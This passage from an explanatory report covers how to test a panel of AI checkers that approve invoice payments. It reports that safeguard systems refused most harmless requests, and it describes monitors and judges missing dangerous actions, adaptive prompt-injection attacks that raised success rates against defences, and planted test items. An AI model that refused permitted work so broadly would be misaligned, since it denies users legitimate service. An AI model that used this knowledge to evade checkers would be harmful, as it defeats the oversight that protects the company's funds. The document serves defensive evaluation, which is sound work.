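A baseline also matters when every safeguard receives the same texts. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran 800 attack texts through all seven safeguards and found that one filter and one probe had a phi of exactly 1. Neither had blocked any texts, so their results were the same as the unprotected model's. On Llama 2, the other probe blocked 514 of the 800 texts but prevented few successful attacks, because most of the texts it blocked would have failed anyway.

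### What happened when the safeguards worked together

The stock-sentence attack beat all seven safeguards together 2 per cent of the time, about as often as it beat the guard model alone. Without the guard, it beat the other six together 57 per cent of the time. When those six were tested separately, it beat every one of them on only 47 per cent of requests, so combining the separate results would have overstated the system's protection.

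Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute this gap to interactions between the safeguards, but luck could explain much of it. An attack that succeeds 74 per cent of the time with no safeguard won't succeed on the same requests in every run. With a phi of 0.62 between runs, the share of requests on which two runs both succeed is

0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.67, or 67 per cent.

Combining two separate runs would make it look as if something had stopped 7 per cent of the attacks, even with no safeguard present. The researchers tested four pairs of safeguards together and found gaps of 7 to 9 percentage points, about what chance alone would produce. Whatever the cause of the gaps, separate attack results are a poor basis for predicting how a combined system will perform.

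The evidence of interaction is stronger for false refusals, because the harmless requests were the same in every test. When each safeguard was tested alone, 60 of 100 harmless requests were refused with at least one of them. The assembled system refused 83, including 23 that were not refused with any single safeguard. Some safeguards change the prompt or the way the model produces its answer, so two together can cause refusals that neither causes alone. The assembled system also refused 398 of the 400 harmless requests in another set.

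These percentages are not a reliable guide to invoice checkers, because the study tested jailbreaks rather than injections, used models that are weak by current standards, and relied on an automated grader to decide which answers were harmful. Any panel still needs a baseline and a test of the whole system.

### A test procedure for the invoice panel

The company can list every source that could mislead a checker, as in He and Yu's count, and which checkers each source should reach. It can then test that list in a copy of the system that cannot send money. Testers plant a harmless item with a different code word in each source: the invoice, the supplier lookup, the search index, the shared memory and the agent's transcript. They then search each checker's recorded input for the code words. If the invoice's code word appears in the input of a checker that should receive only the register,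 that checker is less separate from the ones that read the invoice than the designers thought.

A model that summarises the invoice may drop the code word but keep the rest of the message, so each item should also contain a recognisable false fact, such as the number of a test account the company owns. Testers can look for that number in the summaries and see which checkers approve a payment to it.

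Next, the company runs a large set of bad payments through the whole panel. Every checker should judge every case, even after another has rejected it, because stopping at the first rejection leaves the remaining verdicts unknown. *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Systems* similarly argues that recording each channel's failures gives more evidence than recording only whether the system failed. The log should distinguish "approve", "reject", "send to a person" and "no answer".

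The company should also run the same cases with the checkers switched off. If the paying agent ignores a planted instruction, no bad payment reaches the panel, and the panel shouldn't get credit for stopping one. The test should include genuine invoices too, so that the company can measure how many good payments the panel blocks.

Test cases must not give away the answer. Yang gave a DeepSeek judge the same dangerous actions with and without a short description written by a person. In one collection of 87 actions, the judge failed to stop seven without the description but stopped all of them with it. An invoice file named "fraud_test_12.pdf" could inflate a checker's results in the same way.

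The log should also record which model produced each verdict. When Yang requested Claude Opus 5, an older version answered 50 of 112 batches, and in 36 of those the logged model name was the only sign of the change. Such a change can affect the results. Of 560 dangerous actions, Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21, though the way Yang ran the tests may explain some of the difference. One version of Opus missed 48 actions in one collection of verdicts and 72 in another with different instructions and batches. The company should therefore repeat the whole test after a change to a model, a prompt, a parser or the way it groups cases, and should not assume that a newer model is better.

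### How many cases the test needs

If a test finds no joint miss, the rule of thumb used for the flight plans gives an approximate upper limit on the true rate, but there is also an exact one. With a true rate of *p*, the chance of seeing no joint miss in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives the highest rate compatible with a clean result at 95 per cent confidence:

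upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, use this formula for small drug trials in which no patient has a particular side effect. For 300 invoices it gives 0.99 per cent, so a clean test shows only that the joint miss rate is probably below about 1 per cent. That is 80 times the 0.0125 per cent the company would calculate by assuming independence. To support the lower figure, it would need

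*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.000125) ≈ 24,000.

| Joint miss rate to rule out | Cases needed with no joint miss | Cases needed with one joint miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 300 | 470 |
| 0.1% or more | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 0.0125% or more | 24,000 | 38,000 |

A panel with a true joint miss rate of 0.5 per cent, 40 times the calculated rate, would have a 22 per cent chance of showing no joint misses in a 300-case test. A panel whose true rate was exactly the calculated 0.0125 per cent would have only a 5 per cent chance of showing none in 24,000 cases. To have an 80 per cent chance, its true rate would have to be about one-thirteenth of that.

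These numbers assume that the cases are independent, but testers often make many invoices from one template. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, corrects for this approximately by dividing the number of cases by

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*,

where *m* is the number of cases per template and *ρ* is the correlation between results from the same template. If the company makes 24,000 invoices from 2,400 templates, ten from each, and the correlation is 0.1, they are worth only about 12,600 independent cases. A clean result would then support a rate of 0.024 per cent, about twice the target. The company also needs this many cases for each type of attack, because Littlewood and Strigini's advice to measure the types separately applies here too.

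A small test can still expose a bad panel. Suppose two checkers each miss 5 per cent of bad payments. In a test of 300 bad payments, we would expect fewer than one joint miss if the checkers were independent, and six or seven if phi were 0.4. Six joint misses would therefore be good evidence against independence, but zero joint misses would be only weak evidence for it.

Kaur also calculates how much a clean test should change someone's beliefs about the failure rate. After 520 clean trials, the odds that the rate is 0.5 per cent rather than 1 per cent increase by a factor of about 14. The same result increases the odds of 0.05 per cent rather than 0.1 per cent by a factor of only 1.3. Kaur argues that for very rare failures, developers need other kinds of evidence instead of ever larger tests. Aircraft engineers have the same problem, because the target for critical electronics can be less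 than one failure in a billion hours. *1-out-of-2 system in which one channel is "quasi-perfect"* notes that testing such a system directly would take too long to be feasible.

The invoice company can avoid part of the problem by having the payment system refuse any account that isn't in the register. Programmers can inspect and test that rule as ordinary code, so the company doesn't need 24,000 invoices to learn whether it works.

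### When a checker sends the payment to a person

Suppose the company tests 1,000 bad payments. All the checkers approve 10 of them, and the panel sends another 30 to staff because at least one checker was unsure and none rejected the payment. The panel blocks the rest. The share of bad payments that go out depends on what the staff do:

payments that go out = payments all checkers approved + payments sent to staff × share that staff approve.

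| What happens to the 30 payments sent to staff | Bad payments that go out | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Staff stop all of them | 10 | 1.0% |
| Staff stop 90 per cent | 13 | 1.3% |
| Staff stop 13.6 per cent | 36 | 3.6% |
| Staff stop none, or nobody looks | 40 | 4.0% |

Counting "send to a person" as a catch assumes the top row of the table. The 13.6 per cent is the share of Anthropic's paid testers who refused a clearly dangerous command, and the staff who review the company's payments may do much better. The company can find out by putting some marked test payments into their queue.

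The counting rule can also make a hesitant checker look more useful than it is. When Yang added a GPT judge to three Claude judges, the GPT judge appeared to catch 21 dangerous actions that the others had missed, but in eight of those cases it had only asked for a review. Requests for review also take up a person's time. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes reporting how often a defence asks a person for approval alongside its success against attacks.

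### Why the attacks must adapt

A fixed set of bad invoices measures how well the panel handles those invoices, but a thief can keep rewriting an invoice until the panel approves it. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes an early demonstration in which the strongest existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time against an agent built on a 2024 version of Claude. Testers then developed new attacks for that model, and the best one succeeded 81 per cent of the time on tasks they had not used during development. Repeated attempts also raised the average success rate on five harmful tasks, from 57 per cent with one attempt to 80 per cent with 25.

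Later defences have the same problem. *AutoDojo* uses a language model to revise injections, telling it only whether earlier ones worked. One filter had stopped every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but 28 per cent of attacks succeeded after six rounds of revision. Defences that track where values come from, such as CaMeL, resisted the attacks much better. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50 per cent of the time against defences with low attack success rates on fixed tests. Part of that increase may come from the choice of cases, because the fixed tests used 420 cases and the adaptive tests used 40 known to be vulnerable.

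For the invoice panel, an adaptive attack should count as successful only if the whole panel approves the payment. Attacks developed against one checker can reveal its weaknesses but may fail on the next, as the varied transfer rates between models suggest. The attackers should also use requests like those employees make. *AutoDojo* found that injections worked more often when the user left more of the task to the document. The request "pay this invoice" leaves both the amount and the account to the document.

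Adaptive tests need a different way of counting trials. If a tester sends 100 versions of an invoice and bases each on the response to the last, Kaur counts them all as one trial because the versions aren't independent. A second trial would have to start over with a different tester or a new automated search.

A failed attack is also weak evidence of robustness if the attack was never likely to work. *RAISED* (2026) describes an attempt to test a defence with an automated attacker that learns from its successes. Against most combinations of model and defence, the attacker had no successes to learn from, and the researchers concluded that its failure was not evidence of robustness.

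Kaur recommends judging whether an attack is good enough by trying it on a system with a known weakness. If an attack beats weak panels 90 per cent of the time and sound panels 10 per cent of the time, its failure raises the odds that a panel is sound ninefold. If it instead beats sound panels 85 per cent of the time, its failure raises those odds by only half. The invoice company could run the same attack on a copy of its panel with the register checker switched off. If the testers can't get a payment past that weaker panel either, their failure against the full panel is little evidence of how well it would stop a thief.
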